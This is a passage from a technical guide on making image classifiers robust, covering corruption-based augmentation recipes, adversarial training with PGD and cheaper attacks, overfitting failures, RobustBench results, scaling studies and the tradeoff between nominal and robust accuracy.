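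Yoo and Yoon offer a more general explanation. They argue that a recipe improves robustness when some of its altered images lie very close to the originals, because the network then settles on weights that can shift a little without raising the loss. DeepAugment's results fit this explanation well. On CIFAR-100, almost none of its images were close to the originals, and it made the network less robust, but on ImageNet it produced as many close images as AugMix and greatly improved robustness.

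Other results fit less well. AugMix and DeepAugment produced the same share of close images on ImageNet, yet AugMix gained almost nothing there. PixMix produced far fewer close images than AugMix on CIFAR-100 and was still the most robust. Having some close images may be necessary, but their number doesn't predict which recipe will do best. The ImageNet figures come from a single run. PixMix also has the same error rate (61.51%) on ImageNet-C and Tiny ImageNet-C, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

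Style transfer isn't always harmful, despite the large loss from style augmentation. When Siedel and colleagues stylised only some of the images, CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 77.4% to 78.9% on ordinary images and from 48.8% to 62.3% on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich's result also came from a mixture of stylised and ordinary images. A team that uses style transfer should keep plenty of unstylised photographs in the training data.

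### Combining synthetic and stylised images

Siedel and colleagues combined style transfer with images from a diffusion model, a type of network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Their recipe for CIFAR-10 has four steps:

1. Take a million labelled synthetic images from a diffusion model.
2. On each pass, replace about half of the real training images with synthetic ones, so that the total number stays the same.
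3. Stylise a share of the images using 1,000 paintings, and do so more often for synthetic images than for real ones.
4. Apply TrivialAugment, which makes one random edit at a random strength, to the real images and to the synthetic images that were not stylised.

Stylising the synthetic images made them more useful for training, although it made them less realistic by the usual measure, which compares their features with those of real photographs. On CIFAR-100, performance peaked with 40–50% of the synthetic images stylised, which made the set's distance from real photographs about three to four times as large. The researchers suggest that generated images have good shapes but flawed textures, and that stylising replaces those textures with ones from paintings.

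Most of the improvement came from TrivialAugment, the simplest method, which alone raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 48.8% to 65.9%. Style transfer added another 4.2 points, and synthetic images added 1.5 more. Synthetic images helped more on Tiny ImageNet, adding 5 points of accuracy on clean images and 3.6 on corrupted ones. The generator for those images was trained on a downsized version of ImageNet, a much larger dataset, so some of the benefit may come from the extra data.

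To tune the training settings, the researchers trained 24 copies of the network in parallel. After every pass through the training data, they replaced the worse copies with duplicates of the better ones and slightly altered the duplicates' settings. They then trained a new network with the best schedule of settings. Its accuracy was 96.81% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 91.94% on corrupted ones, compared with 96.66% and 91.4% to 91.7% for fixed settings. The tuning gained little on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny ImageNet it did worse than fixed settings on both ordinary and corrupted images.

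Longer training helped more. The researchers doubled the usual 300 passes to 600 and used the best combination of extras for each dataset, which for CIFAR-10 meant Random Erasing and noise. They compared the results with NoisyMix, also trained for 600 passes:

| Dataset | Recipe | Nominal accuracy | Accuracy on the 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NoisyMix | 96.86% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic and stylised | 97.01% | 93.54% |
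| CIFAR-100 | NoisyMix | 81.77% | 72.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | Synthetic and stylised | 83.12% | 74.9% |

Stylising images during training takes about as much time as the consistency loss. One pass through CIFAR-100 took 48 seconds, so 600 passes take 8 hours on a single graphics card, compared with an hour and a half for 300 passes of ordinary training. Those times do not include generating the million synthetic images, which came from earlier work.

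The recipe also complicates tuning. The researchers held back a fifth of the training images to choose their settings, but the diffusion model had been trained on those images. Siedel and colleagues warn that this overlap inflates validation accuracy and biases tuning towards too many synthetic images. Anyone who adapts the recipe needs validation images that were not used to train the generator.

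### How far the gains carry over

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on one distortion could outperform people on that distortion and still do very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise did not make networks robust to uniform white noise, although people see the two as similar. Training on more types does not always solve the problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work on blur in which fine-tuning on several kinds at once slightly lowered performance.

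In 2021, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found that a recipe helps most on test corruptions that resemble its own alterations. They built a second set of corruptions, known as C-bar, that differ from the original 15. Siedel and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on both sets:

| Training | Nominal accuracy | Original 15 corruptions | C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 71.6% | 70.5% |
| Random Erasing | 95.9% | 72.9% | 78.4% |
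| Random Erasing and noise | 95.8% | 85.0% | 81.4% |
| AugMix | 95.8% | 86.6% | 82.5% |
| TrivialAugment | 96.8% | 87.1% | 84.3% |
| Synthetic, stylised and TrivialAugment | 96.7% | 91.4% | 86.1% |

Adding noise to Random Erasing gained 12 points on the original corruptions, three of which are noise, but only 3 on C-bar. Random Erasing by itself gained about 1 point on the original set and 8 on C-bar. The recipes with more varied edits kept most of their gains on C-bar. AugMix improved by 15 points on the original corruptions and 12 on C-bar. TrivialAugment beat AugMix in every column and used less training compute, so it is a sensible first choice for a team that doesn't know which corruptions to expect.

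The results on ImageNet are similar. Yang and colleagues report that AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 3.9 on ImageNet-C, 4.6 on the C-bar version and 2.9 on ImageNet-3DCC, a set of 12 corruptions that account for a scene's three-dimensional layout. Early in training, their own method compares how the network's first filters respond to clean and corrupted images, keeps the steadier half and replaces the others with altered copies of these. Adding it to TrivialAugment improved the ImageNet-C score from 70.3 to 67.7, but slightly worsened the C-bar score and lowered nominal accuracy by 1.4 points.

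Software generates all of these corruptions. In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared many ImageNet classifiers on natural changes, such as newly collected photographs, and found that robustness to synthetic corruptions gave little or no robustness to natural changes. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in driving scenes. They tested six networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using software corruptions and real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Their method increased the overlap between predicted and true regions by about 4 points on average under software corruptions but by less than 1 point in real conditions. The network that gained the most under software corruptions, 6.3 points, did slightly worse in real weather.

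Networks have even more trouble with a change in the type of image. Yoo and Yoon trained networks on some types, such as photographs and paintings, and tested them on a type left out of training, such as sketches. PixMix made almost no difference on one of their two collections and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on the other. DeepAugment lowered accuracy by 15 and 24 points. Only AugMix raised accuracy on both collections, and its gains were small (2.3 and 0.3 points).

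Tests like ImageNet-C are less informative for newer models. Blurred and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web, so a model trained on billions of web images has already seen much of what ImageNet-C contains. LAION-C, released in 2025, therefore uses six artificial distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to these models. In its developers' tests, the distortions still seriously challenged current models, although the best models now matched or beat the best human observers.

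Pretraining on a large collection of images also reduces the gain from a training recipe. Siedel and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on the Tiny ImageNet classes. Their recipe raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 54.6% to 62.0%, compared with 24.7% to 49.3% for a smaller network trained from scratch. The pretrained network without the recipe was still more accurate than the smaller network with it.

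None of the recipes offers useful protection against a deliberate attack. Yoo and Yoon attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, and every network misclassified at least 98% of the images, whichever recipe it was trained with.

### A medical case

The changes that matter in medical images differ from those that matter in web photographs. For example, a scanner's settings can alter contrast, and pressing an ultrasound probe too hard can reduce it. Developers rarely test for such changes. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite a review of 516 studies of AI for diagnosis from medical images, fewer than 6% of which tested their system on outside data.

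One study trained classifiers on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound frames, then tested them on images with altered contrast. It measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true answer. Classifiers trained only on ordinary images did much worse when the contrast changed. On X-rays, those trained on contrast-altered copies, either directly or through AugMix, did better.

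The drawbacks depended on the type of scan. On mammograms, direct contrast training and AugMix both worsened Brier scores on ordinary images but improved them on high-contrast images. On ultrasound, direct contrast training overfitted so badly that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left it out of the results. The ultrasound dataset's 3,119 frames come from only 195 videos, and they don't say whether they kept each video's frames together when they split the data. If they didn't, near-identical frames in the training and test sets make the ultrasound results look better than they should.

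The same alterations appeared in training and in the test, as with DeepTest's fog, so the experiment does not show how the classifiers would perform on images from another hospital's scanner. The researchers list clinical validation as future work.

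## Training against worst-case attacks

The corruption recipes leave networks open to attack because none of them searches for the change that most harms a particular network. Adversarial training runs this search and repeats it for every batch of images because the weights keep changing.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

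where x is an image, y its correct label, f the network and L the loss. The perturbation δ has one entry for each colour value in the image, and no entry may exceed the budget ε in either direction. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the δ that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum is the ordinary job of training, applied to the attacked images.

In this plain form, the objective has no term for nominal images. The network is trained only on the worst version of each image that the attack can find, which is one reason nominal accuracy falls.

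Finding the exact maximum is infeasible, so developers approximate it with *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, which Madry and colleagues made the standard method in 2017. One training step goes as follows:

1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to each image in the batch.
2. Run the network on the perturbed images, compute the loss, and work backwards to find how the loss would change with each colour value.
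3. Move every colour value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the budget by clipping any change larger than ε, and clip values that are no longer valid colours.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the program has made K moves.
6. Compute the loss on the final images with their original labels, and update the weights to lower it.

With ε = 8 and α = 2, a colour value of 120 on the 0–255 scale can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and the gradient points upwards each time, the attack moves it to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. If the gradient then changes direction, the value drops to 126. Ten steps of 2 cover 20 levels, enough to cross the whole range of 16 and move partway back.

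The attack uses only the sign of each gradient because the budget limits each colour value separately. Changing a value that matters little doesn't reduce how far a more important one can change.

Step 6 treats the attacked image as fixed, even though changing the weights would also change the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this when δ is the true maximum. PGD only gets close to the maximum, so in practice the weight update is approximate too. If the attack is much too weak, the network trains on easy examples and may only appear robust.

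### What it costs

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass for each batch. PGD training with K attack steps needs K + 1 of each, one for every attack step and one for the weight update. A run that takes 20 GPU-hours with ordinary training therefore takes about 220 at K = 10.

This simple count is somewhat too high. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the arithmetic in a 10-step training loop and found it equal to 27 forward passes, against about 3 for ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore takes 9 times as much computation, or 180 GPU-hours in the example. The count is lower because of the backward passes. A backward pass that computes gradients for all the weights takes about as much computation as two forward passes, but the attack needs gradients only for the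 image, which take about as much as one. Ten attack steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, therefore equal 20 forward passes. The attack also needs one pass on the clean image, and the loss and weight update account for the other six.

Their loss, TRADES, compares the network's output on the clean image with its output on the attacked one, so each update involves two images. A plain loss on the attacked image alone needs 23 forward passes by the same count, and the run takes about 153 GPU-hours. Software that needlessly computes weight gradients at every attack step brings the total back up to 220 GPU-hours.

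The multiplier applies to everything else that improves robustness, including larger networks and more training images. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, argues that the method is hard to scale up because attacks must be generated during training.

### Cheaper attacks

The obvious way to shorten training is to take a single attack step of size ε, as in the panda example. This attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With K = 1, the simple count gives two forward-backward passes per batch, so the 20-hour run takes about 40 hours. In 2020, Wong and colleagues added a random start, which made single-step training much more dependable.

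*Free adversarial training*, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, generates attacks with almost no extra computation. The backward pass that computes gradients for the weights can also compute the gradient for the image, so the program uses each pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. It trains on each batch several times in a row, and the perturbation grows a little with each repeat. If every batch runs eight times, the program makes one eighth as many passes through the data, which keeps total computation about the same as in ordinary training. The drawbacks are that each attack step uses gradients computed before the latest weight update, and that the network trains on the same images many times before moving to new ones.

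A third way to save computation is to start the attack from an old perturbation instead of a random one. Zhao and colleagues describe versions that take it from the previous batch, from the same image's attack in the previous pass through the data, or from a running average of past gradients. A single step from a good starting point can produce an attack as strong as several steps from a random one. At one byte per colour value, storing a perturbation for every image takes about 150 megabytes for CIFAR-10 and about 190 gigabytes for ImageNet at the usual resolution. The program also has to realign each stored perturbation whenever it crops or flips the image differently.

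The early results for these methods are now history, but they show what the savings cost. RobustBench has re-tested them all on CIFAR-10 with the same attacks, at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Network | Nominal accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| PGD (Madry and colleagues, 2018) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Free (Shafahi and colleagues, 2019) | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% |
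| Single step, random start (Wong and colleagues, 2020) | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| PGD, stopped early (Rice and colleagues, 2020) | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |

The first number in a WideResNet's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width as a multiple of the basic design. Free training's robust accuracy was 2.6 points lower than PGD's on the same network. The single-step method came within a point of PGD with a much smaller network, which is impressive for the amount of compute it uses.

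On ImageNet the gap is wider. The May 2026 copy of Croce and colleagues' software results page lists a single-step ResNet-50 with 55.62% accuracy on ordinary images and 26.24% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. Two other attack-trained ResNet-50s have robust accuracies of 29.22% and 34.96%, and also do better on ordinary images. The training schedules differ, so the single-step attack probably accounts for only part of the gap.

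### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training has its own failure, a sudden collapse in robustness. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy against multi-step attacks dropping to 0% within a few passes through the data, while accuracy against the single-step attack rises sharply. A developer who tracks only accuracy against the training attack will think the run is going unusually well.

A single-step attack measures the slope of the loss at the starting image and jumps the full distance ε, which works if the loss keeps rising along the way. Suppose an image's loss is 0.2 with no perturbation, 1.5 halfway along the jump and 3.0 at the end, so the jump finds a good attack. Training then lowers the loss at the end point, but the network can achieve this by bending the loss curve so that the loss at those three points becomes 0.2, 4.0 and 0.1. The jump now lands on a harmless image, while an attack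 that takes smaller steps finds the peak in the middle.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found an early sign of this. Some supposed attacks have a lower loss than the original image, as in the bent curve above. A few of these "abnormal" examples appear before the collapse, when the network is only slightly distorted. In the paper's experiments, adding a penalty that limits them prevented the collapse with almost no extra computation.

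Researchers have offered other accounts of the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely loses features shared by several classes, such as the wheels that help identify both cars and trucks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that doesn't show in the training loss. These accounts may well be compatible, since they describe the same event at the level of the loss, the features and the weights.

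*SORA* sorts the remedies by their main idea. Some add randomness to the attack, such as Wong and colleagues' random start, which varies where the attack lands so that it is less likely to keep missing points of high loss. Others adapt the step size to each image, or start from earlier perturbations. New remedies were still appearing in 2026, so it would be unwise to treat the problem as solved. As a safeguard that takes little compute, the team can attack a few hundred held-out images with 10 or 20 PGD steps after each pass through the training data. If accuracy has collapsed, the team can go back to the last good copy of the weights and continue training with a multi-step attack or a smaller step size.

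### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a slower problem: after a certain point, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising while robust accuracy on new images falls. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the usual timing in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a 10-step attack. The model's robust test accuracy jumped when the learning rate dropped after 100 passes through the data, then declined for the rest of the run.

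The damage is hard to see on ordinary images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compared networks at their peak with the same networks at the end of training and found test images that the networks still classified correctly when unaltered but no longer when attacked. The networks had kept the useful features but had also memorised noise in their training images, and an attacker can exploit that noise to override the right answer.

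The standard remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point in training when the network did best on attacked validation images. Rice and colleagues used it for their entry in the table above, which beat the 2018 PGD entry by more than 9 points. Their network was twice as wide, so early stopping does not explain the whole gap. They reported 58% robust accuracy, which fell to 53.42% under RobustBench's stronger tests.

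Early stopping is still useful with newer methods. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested Muon, a recent alternative to stochastic gradient descent, the usual rule for updating weights. Muon reached the same robustness with about a third of the training, which would shorten the 220-hour run to about 73 hours. Robust overfitting still set in late in training, and the paper recommends choosing the final weights by their robust accuracy on validation images.

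*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that a bilevel version of the objective, in which the attack maximises a different quantity from the loss that training minimises, avoids robust overfitting. The final weights performed about as well as the best weights found during training. Training on so much data that the network rarely sees an image twice can also avoid robust overfitting, and most of the best current results rely on this approach.

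### The best results on RobustBench

RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that runs without manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, and the fourth uses random search instead of gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks, and an image counts as correct only if all four fail.

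The best entry for each dataset was:

| Dataset | Date of copy | Budget ε | Nominal accuracy | Robust accuracy | Synthetic training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 April 2026 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 April 2026 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 50 million |
| ImageNet | 22 May 2026 | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | none listed |

The ImageNet figure was measured at half the attack budget used for CIFAR-100, so it does not mean that large photographs are easier to defend than small ones. A normally trained ResNet-50 on the same list classifies 76.52% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly and none under attack.

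Progress on CIFAR-10 has been steady but slow. The best robust accuracy rose from 44.04% for the 2018 method to 65.87% in late 2020, 70.69% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. The April 2026 copy of RobustBench has no entry newer than 2024, which may mean that nobody has beaten the record or that fewer people are submitting. RobustBench ranks entries by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, so one entry from June 2024 that scored 75.28% on AutoAttack is ranked at 73.10%, its accuracy under an attack adapted to that defence.

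When each colour value can change by about 3%, the best listed network still misclassifies more than a quarter of test images, in a ten-class task where ordinary networks now score close to 100% on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues found that networks were far less robust on deer than on other classes, although the differences between classes tended to shrink as overall robustness improved.

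### How much more compute would help

The record CIFAR-10 entry came from Bartoldson and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the problem was simply a lack of scale. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images each. The images came from seven generator settings of differing quality, and with rare exceptions a network saw each image only once. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

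loss = A / N^p + B / D^q + E

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The constants A, B, p and q determine how fast the loss falls as the network and dataset grow. E is the loss that remains when both are infinitely large. Poorer synthetic images raise E and change B, so the formula can be used to predict results with better images.

According to the fit, as the compute budget rises, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate if the synthetic images are good. The previous record-holder had used too large a network and too few images. With a similar compute budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. They also estimate that halving a network from its best size raises training compute by only about 10%, which is worthwhile for a team that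 will run the network many times.

To set the record, they trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. The run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By their rule of thumb, training Llama-7B, an early open language model, took about 4 × 10²², so the run used a few per cent as much compute. The resulting model only had to sort images 32 pixels wide into ten classes, and it still misclassified 26% of attacked images.

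Their formula predicts that further scaling would slowly raise robust accuracy to a limit of about 90%. Perfect synthetic images would lower the floor E only from 0.56 to 0.48. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. That estimate extrapolates nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run and assumes today's networks and training method, so the exact number is unreliable. The prediction of slow growth is better supported, because the formula also predicted results for generator settings left out of the fit.

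The ceiling near 90% on accuracy under attack is explained by attacked images that people also misclassify. Researchers asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. The people got about 64% right on average. They judged 727 images invalid because the images no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39% of these, the attack had produced something that looked like a different class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. If people classified every image outside the 2,629 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

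As with the 6 that becomes a 9 when turned upside down, an attack can make the original label wrong. A budget of 8/255 is meant to be too small for this, and against an ordinary network it usually is. Attacks on a robust network have to change what the picture shows, so the original label is wrong more often as the network becomes more robust. Early results from the same study suggest that attacks generated during training can also produce images that no longer match their labels, which would teach the network errors.

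The human study was small. Its three participants were all members of the research team, and they saw only images that had fooled the network. Removing the 727 invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but nobody had checked for invalid images among those it classified correctly, so the correction could only raise the figure. Even so, 100% robust accuracy at this budget is probably not a sensible target.

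### Other kinds and sizes of attack

A robust accuracy figure applies only to the kind and size of perturbation tested. The budgets so far are ℓ∞ budgets, which limit the change to each colour value separately. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

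Some changes within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 exceed the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, and vice versa. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and moving every one by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Moving a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 limit but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

Two classifiers can be equally robust to one type of attack but not to another. Suppose one toy classifier bases its answer on the average of all 3,072 input values and the other on a single value, and each changes its answer if that number shifts by 0.1. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can shift either number by at most 0.031, so both classifiers hold. An ℓ2 attack of 0.5 can shift the average by at most 0.009 but the single value by 0.5, so only the second classifier fails. Attack size also matters, since both classifiers withstand an ℓ∞ attack of 16/255 but fail at 26/255.

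Real networks fall between these extremes, and their design affects how much robustness carries over. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained ImageNet networks on ℓ∞ attacks and tested them on ℓ2 attacks and ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the changes. They replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolutions. This improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, and to the unseen attacks even more.

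A team that expects several kinds of attack can train on all of them. It then needs to measure *union accuracy*, the share of images that the network gets right under every kind. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* recommends choosing the saved version of the network with the highest union accuracy, because the version that is best against one kind of attack may be poor against another.

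### Attack training and corruptions

Robustness to attacks carries over only partly to corruptions. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images in the heaviest simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks got 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1%. The explanation they point to is that attacks mostly alter fine detail, so attack training pushes a network to rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog washes out.

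Averaged over all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, attack training does help:

| Training | Network | Nominal accuracy | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 73.46% |
| ℓ∞ attacks, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.32% | 76.78% |
| ℓ∞ attacks, 8/255, extra real images | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23% | 82.82% |
| ℓ2 attacks, 0.5, extra real images | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.74% | 88.23% |
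| AugMix, no attacks | WideResNet-40-2 | 95.08% | 88.82% |

Training on ℓ2 attacks carried over better to noise, blur and weather than training on ℓ∞ attacks, in a comparison by the same researchers using the same network design. AugMix did slightly better than either, with a far smaller network and no attack steps. A team worried only about noise, blur and weather can therefore use a simple recipe that takes much less computation than adversarial training, but no similarly simple recipe protects against attackers.

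The benefit can also vanish on larger images. A WideResNet-50-2 trained on ℓ∞ attacks classifies 36.09% of ImageNet-C images correctly, compared with 39.48% for a smaller ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Corruption lowers the attack-trained network's accuracy by less (33 points against 37), but it still scores lower because its accuracy on ordinary photographs is only 68.64%, compared with 76.72% for the ResNet-50.

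Adversarial training can also make unfamiliar images harder to detect. Croce and colleagues tested whether CIFAR-10 classifiers became less confident on images outside their classes, such as house numbers and close-ups of textures. Confidence separated these images from real CIFAR-10 images less well in networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks than in ordinary networks, but about equally well in networks trained on ℓ2 attacks. A team that plans to use low confidence to detect failures should therefore set and test its threshold again after adversarial training.

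## Why performance on ordinary inputs falls and how to limit the loss

Training on attacks usually lowers a network's accuracy on ordinary images (its nominal accuracy), and the corruption recipes also lowered nominal accuracy on ImageNet. Researchers disagree about why. If the cause is too little training data, a team can shrink the loss by adding more, but if robustness and nominal accuracy truly conflict, the team can only choose how much nominal accuracy to give up.

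### A toy problem where the conflict is provable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, which equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each input also has many weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with variance 1 and a mean slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1.

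Suppose there are 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.3 for class +1. Each feature alone points to the right class only 62% of the time. Their average has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 1/√100 = 0.1, so the mean lies three standard deviations above zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.6. For an input of class +1, the attacker lowers each weak feature by 0.6, which moves the mean of their average from 0.3 to −0.3. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.6 can't change its sign.

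| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Uses only the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Ordinary training favours the weak features because together they predict the class better than the strong one does. Adversarial training shifts the model towards the strong feature, so accuracy on ordinary inputs falls by almost 5 points.

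A better classifier can't avoid this. After the attack, the weak features of a class +1 input look exactly like those of class −1. An attacked +1 input with a correct strong feature therefore looks the same as an ordinary −1 input with a wrong one, and the classifier has to give both the same answer. Suppose it is right on 99% of ordinary inputs. The strong feature is wrong on five in every 100 ordinary inputs, so even if all the classifier's errors fall on those five, it follows the strong feature on only one of them. Under attack it then also follows the strong feature one time in five, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.2 × 95% = 19%. By the same reasoning, a classifier with 96% nominal accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy. More training data would not change these limits, because they come from the data distribution and the attack.

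Which classifier does better under attack depends on how far the attacker can shift each feature. If the limit is 0.1, the average of the weak features still lies two standard deviations on the correct side of the decision boundary, and the first classifier is right 97.7% of the time under attack, more often than the strong feature alone. The strong feature does better only when the attacker can shift each feature by more than about 0.14. A team that trains against much larger shifts than its attackers can make may therefore give up useful features without any benefit.

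### Whether real images contain the same conflict

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in handwritten digits. A linear classifier trained normally gave some weight even to features only weakly related to the answer, while one trained on attacks ignored them. When the researchers trained a classifier on only the strongly related features, it was robust without attacks in its training. Adding weaker features raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness.

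*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compared 18 ImageNet classifiers, also found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. That correlation doesn't establish a fixed tradeoff, and the best networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list have since improved on both measures at once.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the usual image collections contain no conflict in principle between accuracy and robustness. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures for house numbers and ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

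| Images | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance, test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Some ImageNet classes | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In every row, the classes are at least three times as far apart as the attack can reach. Yang and colleagues proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that withstands every attack up to size r. It assigns each image to the nearest class, which works because an attack of size r moves an image at most r away from its own class and leaves it at least r away from every other. For CIFAR-10, r is about 0.106, or 27 steps on the 0–255 scale, while the usual attack size is 8 steps.

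The classifier in the proof requires every possible image of each class, but a team only has samples. Comparing a new photograph pixel by pixel with stored ones is a poor way to tell a cat from a dog, so the theorem gives little guidance on how to train a network that is both accurate and robust.

There is also some evidence that an attack of the usual size can move an image into another class. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about 280 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images looked like a different class after an attack of 8/255. This is compatible with the distances above because an attacked image can look like a deer to a person without closely matching any deer photograph in the dataset. For those images, no classifier can both keep the original label under attack and agree with people.

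Classes are less reliably separated outside curated photographs. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found eight fully separated. The other five had examples with very similar features but different labels, and in the worst case about a third of the examples had to be removed to separate the classes. The distance required to count as separated was tiny, so even the separated datasets may leave little room for robustness to attacks of realistic size.

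### Too little data

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn from the available examples. Schmidt and colleagues showed this in 2018 for a simplified problem with two bell-shaped clouds of points. One labelled example can be enough to reach 1% error on ordinary inputs, but a robust classifier needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d / log d, where d is the number of input values. By this formula, going from CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values, to ImageNet photographs at the usual resolution, with 150,528, raises the number of examples needed nearly fivefold.

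In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a problem in which one classifier does well on both ordinary and attacked inputs. They showed that adversarial training can still lower accuracy on ordinary inputs when data are limited.

In an apparently contrary result, Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training images, adversarial training raised nominal accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. As they added images, the benefit shrank, and then the adversarially trained networks fell behind ordinary ones. The two results can be reconciled. With very little data, an ordinary network overfits, and attacked copies help much as any data augmentation would. With more data, the ordinary network no longer needs that help, but the robust one is still short of examples. The full datasets in these experiments contain tens of thousands of images, while today's most robust CIFAR-10 networks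 train on hundreds of millions.

Measurements of overfitting support the data explanation. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy for the three most robust training methods they tested. For two of these methods, adding *dropout*, which randomly switches off units of the network during training to discourage memorising, narrowed the gaps and raised both nominal and robust accuracy on the two datasets they tried. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with networks whose output provably can't change faster than their input. The hard part was learning robust classifiers that generalise to new images, and the amount of training data mattered a great deal.

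### Margins, gradients and hard examples

Another explanation is that attack training makes margins too large. The *margin* is the shortest distance from an image to the boundary where the network's answer changes. Attack training pushes this boundary away from the training images, in some directions further than the budget requires, and images of the neighbouring class then end up on the wrong side. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) adds extra examples beyond the attacked ones, labelled to stop the boundary from moving too far.

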